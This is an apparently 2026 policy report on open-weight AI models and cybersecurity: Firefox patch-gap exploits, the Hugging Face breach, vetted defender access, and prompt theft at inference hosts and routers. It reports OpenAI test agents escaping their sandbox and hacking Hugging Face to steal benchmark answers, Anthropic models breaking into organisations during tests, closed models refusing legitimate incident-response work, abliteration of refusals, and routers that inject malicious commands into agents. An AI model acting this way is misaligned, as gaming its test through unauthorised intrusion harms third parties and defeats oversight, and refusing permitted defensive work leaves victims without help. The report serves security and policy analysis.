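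I think this goes a little too far. A provider may not be able to judge a single request, but it can ask customers who they are, and it has many chances to notice misuse during a run of 12 to 48 hours that ends in a web page for stealing files. Anthropic has also tightened its filters since the Addis Ababa case, and the simple techniques that defeat GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude. Someone who repeated Epoch AI's experiment on a current closed model without disguising it would therefore probably be detected or blocked, though a patient attacker with a plausible cover story might still succeed.

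An attacker can alter an open-weight model and run the copy privately. Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by "abliteration", a way of editing the weights, and that the altered model could still do most of its normal tasks.

How much this adds depends on what the attacker could have used instead. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with a rate λ at which each group would obtain an equally useful model if the developer kept its own closed. If the model is worth q to a group, publishing the weights adds, after t years,

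q × e^(−λt)

Commey starts by assuming λ = 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, publication is worth 39 percent of q to sophisticated attackers, because most of them would have found a substitute anyway, and 50 percent to defenders. It is worth nearly all of q to opportunists, who have almost no other route (λ close to zero). Commey finds that the best release policy changes with these assumed rates, but the formula still helps with the Firefox case because Epoch AI was imitating an opportunist. A state intelligence service presumably had people who could read Firefox patches long before GLM-5.3 came out.

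### What attackers have done so far

Attackers already move quickly when a flaw becomes public. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026*, reports that attackers targeted the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after a flaw was disclosed, and another tool, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Cornelißen mentions a programmer maintaining software for the OCaml language whose proposed security fix drew a scan within ten minutes. None of these cases shows that an open-weight model was involved.

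Few attacks using open-weight models are well documented, and in one of the clearest cases the model contributed only modestly. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. LameHug sent requests through Hugging Face to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, which returned Windows commands for gathering documents and information about the infected computer. A programmer could have written those commands into the malware. The attackers also used a hosted copy of the model, so the host could have cut them off.

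Other evidence consists of discussion and opinion. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint says hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2. Uren argues that the Addis Ababa hacker could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine. This is plausible, because those break-ins needed no frontier skill. But the hacker's campaign, the best-documented low-skill campaign of the year, relied on closed models.

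Investigators are likely to undercount attacks that use open-weight models. When someone runs a model privately, no provider has logs to search, and a finished exploit rarely shows which model wrote it. OALABS learned which models the Addis Ababa hacker had used because the hacker left the files on a server.

Cheap exploits won't necessarily lead to an equal rise in successful attacks, because criminals also have to find victims, get the malicious page in front of them and turn stolen files into money. They already have many old flaws to exploit, too. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, often because a patch needs testing or means taking a system offline.

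### How Mozilla and other defenders are responding

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the stable release faster, and not publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws they fix. They advise software projects to assume that attackers will use every published fix to attack the current release.

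Mozilla has halved its release cycle and now updates Firefox weekly, as Google does with Chrome. This shortens the time between publishing a fix and shipping it but doesn't eliminate it. If Mozilla publishes a fix at a random point in the week and ships it in the next weekly release, the fix waits three and a half days on average, while GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to turn a fix into an exploit. Bobby Holley, a Mozilla engineer, says browsers need several days of testing before release and that users don't always install updates immediately (Antipov, 2026, *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*).

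Mozilla also plans to publish fixes for the part of Firefox that displays web pages and fixes for the sandbox at different times. An attacker usually needs one flaw to run code in the first and another to escape the second. Thomas explains in *Pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that Mozilla wants to separate the fixes so that each reveals only one of the two flaws. Mozilla announced the plan on 29 October but did not give a start date.

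Staggering would have made Epoch AI's attacks harder, but it might not have stopped the latest ones, in which GLM-5.3 found the second flaw without a published fix to guide it. The plan therefore depends on Mozilla finding such flaws first. Since February, Mozilla has used Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models to search for them. Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to selected security specialists, then proved the existence of 81 flaws that earlier models had missed, and that OpenAI's researchers sent proposed fixes with them.

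Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this favours defenders in the long run. Attackers used to benefit from flaws that only a skilled person could find after months of work. If machines make every flaw easy to find, defenders can find them too and repair them for everyone. This is a good argument for a well-staffed project like Firefox, but its flaws have not yet run out. Firefox 159 alone fixed 167, according to KultureGeek's *Firefox 159 est disponible pour corriger 167 failles de sécurité*, which adds that Mozilla's notes mention no known attacks using them. The total is partly due to a change in counting, since Mozilla now publishes a separate entry for each memory flaw its own staff find instead of grouping them under one. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

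Finding flaws faster also gives attackers more fixes to read. Antipov reports that Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has also seen signs that GLM-5.3 can exploit some flaws that stronger models found first. Because a months-old model can use the fixes to benefit from the newest model's discoveries, its capability lag matters less during the patch gap.

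Some fixes give attackers less to work with because they remove a whole type of flaw. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes reports from security researchers who had escaped the sandbox by tampering with shared objects in a privileged part of the browser. Mozilla changed Firefox's design to freeze those objects instead of fixing each case separately, and the AI models that later tried the same method failed to escape.

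Open-weight models can also help defenders. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has published a ledger of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and they may have neither Mozilla's staff nor its early access to closed models. They also have to fix the flaws the model finds, and each fix opens another patch gap.

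According to Cornelißen, Ament and colleagues worry most about router firmware and phone operating systems, because updates for these often take weeks or months to reach users. An exploit built in two days would work for most of that time.

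## Hugging Face's use of open-weight models after it was hacked

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. Its staff first tried to investigate the attack with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so they used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The case is a good argument for defenders to keep a capable model on their own machines, but a weaker one for publishing the strongest models, because AI companies also offer vetted defenders closed models with fewer restrictions.

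### The break-in

OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit software flaws. To measure the most the models could do, OpenAI reduced their refusals and left off the filters that protect its public service. The test machines had no direct internet access, but OpenAI (2026) says the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied the machines with program packages. The models inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's solutions and broke in to steal them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which OpenAI says it never meant to release.

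The agents were active for about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring alerted the company, which shut the agents out and replaced the credentials they had taken. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source.

### Why the closed models refused

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, too many for staff to read quickly. The team first sent this material to frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include the intruder's commands, its exploit code and traces of the machines that controlled the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's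 Opus and Fable, and that they "refused a large part of that work".

Hugging Face says such safeguards cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The hacker in Addis Ababa exploited the same weakness by posing as an authorised tester.

The stricter classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the June order may also have helped block Hugging Face's requests, but the company did not say in its disclosure which safeguard stopped them.

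### What GLM-5.2 did

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. Agents built on the model analyzed the full log to reconstruct the order of events and list the credentials the intruder had touched. They also separated real damage from decoy activity and extracted the traces that security staff use to look for the same intruder elsewhere. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

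Much of the intruder's code was hard to read because the agents had split it into pieces and encrypted it. In a summary of its later technical timeline, Hugging Face credited open-weight models, "in particular" GLM-5.2, with deciphering most of it (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*).

GLM-5.2 was much less capable than the models that carried out the attack. But investigating an attack presumably takes less skill than finding unknown flaws, because the evidence is in the logs and the investigator can try again after a wrong guess. GLM-5.2 is also unlikely to refuse to help a victim read logs, since its refusals in CAISI's tests depended on a stated malicious purpose.

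### The case for giving defenders open weights

Hugging Face advises other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a capable model they can run themselves. It argues that attackers follow no usage policy, while a defender who relies on a hosted model can lose its help during an emergency. Willison (2026) calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting software security, and the industry letter that Microsoft published repeats the argument.

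Running the model in-house also kept the attacker data, and the credentials in it, on Hugging Face's systems. The company did not yet know that the agents that had broken in were OpenAI's. If it had sent its logs to OpenAI's models, it would have given OpenAI the evidence. OpenAI might then have recognised its own agents sooner, but a victim would normally want to decide when to share evidence with the party responsible.

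A few other users describe similar refusals. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* reports that its editor's team had its "own version" of the experience. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a developer's claim that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs for $250 after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. Nobody else can check that claim or compare the cost without knowing exactly what the work was.

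David Sacks, the White House adviser, argued instead that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models already do without refusing. Relaxing the safeguards for everyone would help defenders without requiring developers to publish any weights. But it would also help criminals who use hosted models because they lack the machines or the skill to run their own.

Many victims have neither the hardware nor the skill that Hugging Face had. A reader who commented on its disclosure asked whether a much smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B, would be enough for a company without expensive hardware. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's desktop AI computers. The claim is untested, but if true, a medium-sized firm could afford to run the model. A smaller firm could rent GLM-5.2 from an inference host and still avoid most refusals, but it would have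 to send its evidence to an outside company.

### Vetted access to closed models

AI companies can also help defenders by relaxing safeguards for customers whose identities they have checked. OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and by April was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

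OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5's responses depend on the user's level of access. An ordinary user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw gets a warning or a refusal, while a vetted defender gets the exploit and can use it to check that a repair works. OpenAI reserves trying the exploit on a live target for GPT-5.5-Cyber and a smaller group of users. Vetted defenders can also use GPT-5.5 to analyse malware and work out what compiled programs do. This is much of what Hugging Face needed in July, but OpenAI admitted it to the trusted-access programme only after the break-in.

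Anthropic had two programmes at the time. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in April, and Anthropic announced about 150 more in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A separate Cyber Verification Program reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted security teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Hugging Face did not say in its disclosure whether it had applied, so an existing programme might have prevented at least some of the refusals.

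In October Anthropic merged the two programmes into one with three levels. It tested the levels by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multi-stage hacking challenges, five times each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports the results.

| Customer's access | Security work covered | Target time for approval | Trials blocked, of 50 | Trials completed, of 50 |
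|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Code review, patching, sorting alerts | None needed | 50 | 0 |
| Defense | Also incident response and malware analysis | Two days | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team | Also authorised attacks on systems | Two weeks | 0 | 34 |

Specialized Access, the highest level, is for the few organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. Glasswing members moved to that level.

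The 46 blocks under Defense Access were mostly intended, because the challenges were attacks and that access level is for defence. They are weak evidence of how often the safeguards would stop an investigator. An investigator could still be blocked, since Hugging Face's logs were full of attack material and Anthropic warns approved customers that the safeguards may block some permitted work. A more useful test would give the models real incident logs and count the refusals.

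A two-day wait for vetted access is long when a break-in lasts less than five days, so a company has to apply before an attack, just as it would have to set up an open-weight model in advance. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that a security firm needs separate approval, which takes about a week, to investigate on behalf of clients.

The privacy benefit of open-weight models is harder to match. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, unless they already have an exemption. It plans to let eligible companies keep that data in cloud storage they control, but the evidence would still have to pass through Anthropic's model. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its discretion, and a government can cut it off, as one did in June.

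A developer can let a defender run a model in-house without publishing its weights. Commey suggests that critical infrastructure operators could keep a vetted model behind their own security boundary. Alternatively, a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode, limited to one case, with tamper-evident logs for later review. Either would have met Hugging Face's main need. Both must be arranged in advance, and an in-house copy of an unpublished model would also give thieves another place to steal it from.

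### An attacker that was itself a closed model

Hugging Face initially assumed that the attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one. In fact, OpenAI had complete control of the models and had reduced their safeguards for its own test. The imbalance that Hugging Face experienced was between a developer and an ordinary customer, so it provides little evidence about whether criminals have better access to AI than their victims do.

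The episode undermines the idea that keeping weights private keeps a model's abilities contained, because a provider's safeguards do not protect the public when the provider runs its own tests carelessly. Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. PBS reports that Anthropic's models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, broke into three organisations during tests, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

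Yet OpenAI could deactivate and encrypt its research model once it understood what had happened, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public. If a model as strong as those in the July attack were available for download, many more people could deliberately run an agent like the one in that attack.

The evidence about GLM-5.2's contribution comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models. Commey notes that nobody has tested several models on the same logs under matched conditions, or measured how often closed models refuse such work and how long an exemption takes to arrange. Skilled analysts with other tools might have done nearly as well. The case shows that safeguards can block a real victim during an emergency, but not how often this happens.

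### When withholding slows attackers more than defenders

Commey's formula from the Firefox case for what publication adds to a group, q × e^(−λt), is part of a larger model that can help weigh these arguments. The model compares sophisticated attackers with defenders, and these are its main variables.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ_S, λ_D | Yearly rates at which sophisticated attackers (S) and defenders (D) would obtain an adequate substitute; the average wait is 1/λ years |
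| q_S, q_D | How useful the model is to each group |
| t | Years after the decision |
| μ | Yearly rate at which selected defenders get protection in place |
| τ | Length of the defenders' head start, in years |
| m | Harm by opportunists, who have few other routes to such a model |
| I | One-time cost of a release that nobody can undo |

If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, withholding it slows attackers more when they take longer to find a substitute (λ_S < λ_D). If attackers find substitutes faster, withholding mostly hurts defenders. Each group's rate of finding substitutes is the sum of the rates for its routes, such as theft, distillation or a rival's open-weight release.

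Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a rival's release would supply attackers and defenders at a rate of 0.5 a year each, and that attackers can also steal or distil the model at a rate of 0.5. The total rate is then 1.0 for attackers and 0.5 for defenders. A vetted-access programme that reaches defenders at a rate of 1.5 would raise their total to 2.0. Counting the programme as one more route is a simplification, because Commey handles selected defenders separately. The share of each group still without such a model after one year is e^(−λ), where λ is the group's total rate.

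| Group (illustrative) | Rate λ | Average wait | Still without it after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.0 | 1 year | 37% |
| Defenders without vetted access | 0.5 | 2 years | 61% |
| Defenders with vetted access | 2.0 | 6 months | 14% |

Without the vetted-access programme, withholding the model deprives more defenders than attackers. The programme reverses this because most defenders no longer have to wait for the model, but in this example it must reach them at a rate above 0.5 a year to do so. Vetted access can therefore justify keeping a model closed, but only if it reaches ordinary defenders and not just a few large companies.

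The effect of withholding a model depends on how useful it is to each side, as well as how quickly each side can find a substitute. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find a substitute in six months on average and defenders in two years, but the model is five times as useful for attack. Publication then adds 0.68 units of capability to attackers (5 × e^(−2)) and 0.61 to defenders (e^(−0.5)), so withholding the model still deprives attackers of slightly more capability than defenders. Withholding also stops most opportunists, whichever of the other two groups loses more.

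Commey also ran the full model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 percent of them, giving selected defenders a head start before publication in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent, and publication with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions tested, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey changed that range, the share for permanent control ranged from 7.7 to 32.3 percent.

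A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time. The chance that a selected defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute or the weights become public is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, a four-month head start gives a chance of about 50 percent. Mythos Preview's users had roughly that long before GLM-5.3 arrived. If the average defender needs two years instead of about five months (μ = 0.5), the chance falls to 13 percent.

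Project Glasswing's results suggest that fixing software flaws is slower than finding them. Anthropic reported in its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that progress was now limited by how fast flaws could be verified, disclosed and patched, rather than found. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, Anthropic's partners and its own scans had found more than 135,000 flaws by October, and developers had released just over 9,300 patches, about one for every 14 or 15 flaws. One patch can fix several flaws, and the count covers only 33 organisations, so the rate of repair is uncertain.

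## The leak test of AI hosts behind OpenRouter

A company that rents an open-weight model has to send its text to whoever runs the model. From July to November 2026, the security firm Dragos tested what happens to that text by sending about two million prompts containing bait to widely used AI services. Dragos found that attackers had been copying requests at three or more hosting companies without the companies noticing, and OpenRouter removed three hosts in response. Customers who choose an open-weight model for its price may therefore be taking a security risk that the price doesn't reflect. Hosts and routers are also among the few businesses that could still apply rules to a model after its weights are public.

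### How a request reaches a model

A developer who signs up with OpenRouter gets a single API key, a secret code that identifies the account. According to Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, the developer's programs can use that key to reach more than 600 models on more than 80 hosts. A program sends OpenRouter the text and the name of a model. OpenRouter checks the account, chooses a host that offers the model, forwards the text and returns the answer. The developer can ask for the cheapest or fastest host, or name the hosts to use.

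Because any company with enough hardware can offer an open-weight model, the choice may include hosts that spend little on security.

Encryption protects the text while it travels between these companies, but each of them has to decrypt it.

| Stage | Who can read the text | Why they handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | OpenRouter | To choose a host and apply any filters the customer has switched on |
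| Host's entry point | The host | To check the request before a model runs |
| Host's model servers | The host | To produce the answer |
| Onward forwarding, if any | A reseller's supplier or the model's developer | To run the model on the host's behalf |

Customers often don't know when a host forwards their requests. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* reports that Dragos mapped roughly 2,000 routes by studying error messages and how services fetched images. Hundreds of them included a system that Dragos could not identify.

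Customers who worry about this can tell OpenRouter to use only hosts with "zero data retention", either for a whole account or for a single request. OpenRouter's *Zero Data Retention* defines the term as not storing the customer's data for any period. Hosts may still keep content that looks like child sexual abuse material, for review and reporting. A looser tier called Safety Retention limits why a host may keep text, but the host can store a request without first flagging it as suspicious. Customers who only opt out of having their data used for training can still be routed to hosts that store it.

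Before November the zero-retention label relied heavily on trust, because OpenRouter took each host's retention policy from the host's own terms. In OpenRouter's *Data Processing Agreement* with customers, "zero data retention" describes only what OpenRouter stores. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an analysis of OpenRouter's terms, finds that the company neither governs nor warrants how hosts handle personal data. Tangle, a smaller gateway, is stricter. Its *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* says Tangle leaves out operators that merely report which provider they use, because it can't verify them.

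One customer's text might also leak to another. A request that begins with text the host has already cached comes back faster, so someone sharing a cache with another customer could guess at that customer's prompts and time the replies to check the guesses. Most hosts keep each account's cache separate, but OpenRouter can use its own account with a host on behalf of many customers. *CacheProbe* investigates whether this puts them all in one cache.

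### Two million baited prompts

The experiment was led by HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer and the creator of Metasploit, a widely used hacking tool. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports provider breaches, theft of prompts, and hosts that ignored zero-retention settings.

Each prompt contained unique web links and login details, including working keys to empty accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider. If anyone used a secret, Moore could tell which request had leaked and where it had gone.

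*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from at least three hosting companies, beginning with one in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, in late October, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one host during a few short windows. They got a couple of hundred AWS keys and tested some within hours.

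The German blog post *Der Preis war nie das Modell* (2026) points out that some of those keys were in requests that the host had rejected before any model ran. The attackers must therefore have been copying text at the host's entry point. They used the keys to list stored files, search the places where AWS customers keep passwords, and try to create users, which could have kept their access open after the owner cancelled the stolen key. They also tried to switch on AI models in Amazon's Bedrock service, which the victim would have paid for on a real account. In total, they made tens of thousands of calls to AWS with the keys.

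On two of the three hosts, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero retention. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Even a host that deletes everything promptly has to hold the text while the model processes it, and an intruder can copy it then.

Dragos also found leaks that needed no break-in. One marketplace sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price, and a reseller who turns on logging can read and keep the request. Moore sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to someone using the secrets. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, says that the resellers Dragos traced seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. Dragos did not name the marketplace or link it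 to OpenRouter.

One Chinese AI laboratory was also opening the links. Its systems visited links from more than half the prompts that Moore sent to its models from July to October. They also visited links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked "no data collection" or zero retention, so the privacy settings evidently gave no protection. Requests sent through American hosts that resold the laboratory's models led to the same visits.

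Dragos did not name the laboratory, but Root.cz's *Výzkumník posílal AI přihlašovací informace a pak kontroloval jejich zneužití* identifies it as MiniMax. On 24 November MiniMax responded to OpenRouter's findings, saying that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some of them automatically. The company says it has switched this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. Apart from the visits themselves, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

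A link scanner is a believable explanation for automatic visits, but a less obvious one for two other findings in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. Someone opened links months after a single request, and one link turned up in an internal company chat in China. Cybernews doesn't say whose chat it was, so MiniMax may not have been involved.

The test could detect only attackers who used the bait. A thief looking for source code or business plans could read a prompt, ignore the AWS key and leave no trace, so three breached hosts is a minimum. The results also understate the harm because the attackers had no reason to skip other customers' requests, which Dragos says they almost certainly copied too.

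### Three hosts removed, three hosts with disclosures

On 22 November, three days after Dragos published its report, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three hosts and taken the zero-retention label away from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one host's offer of one model. Researchers had flagged some of these hosts, and OpenRouter included other endpoints as a precaution. It says it notified all potentially affected customers and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

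OpenRouter did not name the three hosts, but it linked to statements by three companies. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts* summarises what they disclosed.

| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download samples of stored prompts | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, June and July |
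| Phala | An attacker took over a server handling requests from OpenRouter and obtained application credentials | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | Faulty routing settings sent requests to MiniMax's own service | MiniMax models, 28 May to 11 November |

Press reports disagree about whether these were the three hosts that OpenRouter removed. ENTER.CO says they were, and so does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which cites the security news site BleepingComputer. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that nobody has named the removed hosts and that nothing links the disclosures to the removals. OpenRouter still had not named them as of 1 December, according to the anoni.net article.

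The identification of the removed hosts is probably an inference from OpenRouter's page, which mentions three removals and, under a separate heading, lists three statements. The page also says that not all affected hosts have made public statements, so a removed host may well have made none. It is safer to treat the removed hosts as unnamed.

The three companies with disclosures also don't match the three that Dragos found breached, because Novita reported a routing error and no break-in. Phala's dates fit the large October theft, and Together's could fit the breach that began in July, though neither link is confirmed. If Phala and Together are two of the breached hosts, the public still can't identify at least one other.

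The disclosures involve different kinds of failure. If Together had stored no prompts, the outsider could not have downloaded any. Zero retention would have protected Phala's customers much less, because the attacker was on a machine that processed their requests. Customers who chose Novita had their text sent to another company, in China. A May copy of OpenRouter's *Providers* labels Novita "No training" and "ZDR" (zero data retention). The misrouting began on 28 May and lasted more than five months.

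OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continuously, and is checking whether hosts forward requests to others. This improves on copying promises out of contracts, although a host that steals text without touching the bait would still pass.

Network Security Magazine advises people who have sent passwords or keys through outside hosts since July to replace them. Together's and Novita's dates suggest going back to late May. Customers can also choose their hosts themselves, which matters most for AI agents. An agent usually resends the whole conversation at every step, so a password it reads early on is sent again with each later request. If 5 percent of a router's traffic goes to a breached host and the router picks a host at random for each request, the chance that at least one of 20 requests reaches the breached host is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). A customer who always uses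 one host, chosen at the same odds, has a 5 percent chance of using the breached one, but in that case every request would be exposed.

Buying directly from a large provider cuts out the middlemen, and Dragos considers it the least exposed option short of running the model in-house. Some exposure remains, since Dragos also recorded large US providers returning to open links after a request.

### Small routers that attack their customers

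OpenRouter has a reputation to protect, but many smaller routers sell cheap access to popular models without that restraint. *Your Agent Is Mine*, an April 2026 study, tested 428 of them. According to Coinlive, the researchers bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and independent Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

A router can change text as well as read it. When an AI agent works on someone's computer, the model's answers include commands for the computer to run. A malicious router can replace a command that installs a well-known program with one that installs the attacker's. Coinlive reports that no provider enforces a check that would let users detect such a change.

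| What the router did | Paid (28) | Free (400) | All 428 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 | 9 (2.1%) |
| Used AWS keys planted as bait | – | – | 17 (4.0%) |
| Stole cryptocurrency using a planted key | – | – | 1 (0.2%) |

Two routers used triggers to avoid detection, so a short test could easily miss an attack, and the true number of malicious routers may be higher. A rate of one in fifty is low for a single purchase but bad for a programmer who tries several free routers and lets an agent run commands without asking.

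Routers with honest operators can also pass on other people's attacks. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, and others used it to generate 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens. The researchers also set up poorly secured routers as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. VPN Central's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* reports about 40,000 unauthorised attempts to access these decoys. The traffic exposed 99 credentials in 440 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In 401 of those sessions, the user had approved all the agent's actions in advance, so someone controlling the router could have run commands without anyone noticing.

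These counts are weak evidence about OpenRouter, because the researchers sampled the cheap end of the market. They are more relevant to users who may end up at such routers after a major provider turns them away.

A company can run its own router instead, but must then protect it. LiteLLM, a program that many companies use for this, gets 92 million downloads a month. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* reports that attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and on 21 October. The October version stole credentials, including every AI provider key stored in the router's database. According to Sacra's *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, the March attack affected the start-up Mercor, which allegedly lost one terabyte of source code and three terabytes of customer data. Microsoft (2026) includes a LiteLLM intrusion among its case studies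 of attacks on AI infrastructure.

### The same weights on different hosts

Two hosts running the same model can also give answers of different quality, because one stores the weights less precisely to save memory, cuts off long prompts, or has a fault in the software that turns the model's output into commands for other programs.

For this reason, OpenRouter scores hosts with a feature called Auto Exacto, which re-evaluates them every five minutes on speed, their record of handling tool calls (requests from a model to run another program) and benchmark results. It is on by default for requests that involve tools (OpenRouter, 2026). The use of benchmarks suggests that the same model can perform differently on different hosts.

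Faults in tool calls add up over a long task. Suppose that one host garbles 1 in 1,000 tool calls and another 1 in 100, and that any garbled call ruins the task. An agent that makes 100 calls per task then finishes about 90 percent of its tasks on the first host (0.999^100) and 37 percent on the second (0.99^100). Agents often notice an error and try again, so the real difference would be smaller, but a customer who saw only the results could easily blame the model rather than the host.

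The problem also affects closed models that run in more than one place. In September 2025, Anthropic described three bugs that had affected Claude. According to Tech Trenches, two of them never reached Amazon's Bedrock, which serves the same weights on Amazon's hardware.

A benchmark score for an open-weight model therefore depends partly on the host that ran it. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2 and testing it on its own servers. Customers who want steady quality, like those who want privacy, have reason to pick one host and stay with it, but they then lose some of the benefits of a router, such as automatic switching when that host fails.

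### What hosts and routers could enforce

Most users of the strongest open-weight models depend on a host because the hardware is so expensive. The cheapest complete machine that Dragos lists for running models in-house is Nvidia's DGX Spark, which costs $6,950 and has 128 gigabytes of memory. Holding Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights would take 22 of them, costing about $153,000, and they would run the model slowly. Storing the weights at half the precision would halve the cost, but it would still be far too high for most people.

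Hosts and routers could check customers' identities, filter requests, refuse certain countries or stop offering a model, but at present they require little from customers. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* compares free offers from several of these companies and finds that a throwaway email address is generally enough to get access, without a payment method. Mistral has the strictest requirement, a verified phone number. OpenRouter gives new accounts 50 free requests a day, which rises to 1,000 after a single $10 top-up that the customer need not spend on them. Users who hit a limit can open another account.

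OpenRouter does have filters. In May its list of hosts marked OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock "Moderation required", while the open-weight hosts SiliconFlow and Novita had no such mark. Customers can also add filters that flag, redact or block text, as OpenRouter's *A daily log of product changes, improvements, and new model releases* describes. These filters protect the customer, for example against instructions hidden in a document and meant to take over an agent, so an attacker would leave them off.

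Rambler's *Популярный агрегатор нейросетей OpenRouter отказался от денег россиян* reports that OpenRouter also stopped taking card and cryptocurrency payments from accounts registered in Russia. Those customers could still spend their remaining credit and use free models within limits. This regional control, based on where the customer registered, is much milder than the June order against Anthropic.

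The legal provisions that apply most directly to hosts protect the customer's data rather than restrict what the customer does with the model. OpenRouter's data agreement includes the European Union's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad. In mainland China, a 2023 regulation forbids providers of public AI services from unlawfully keeping records that identify users or unlawfully passing their prompts to others. It applies only to services offered to the public there, so it would not protect a customer in Ohio whose prompt reached MiniMax through an American host. None of these provisions requires a host to identify its customers, and probably no general law does either, since the big hosts accept throwaway email addresses.

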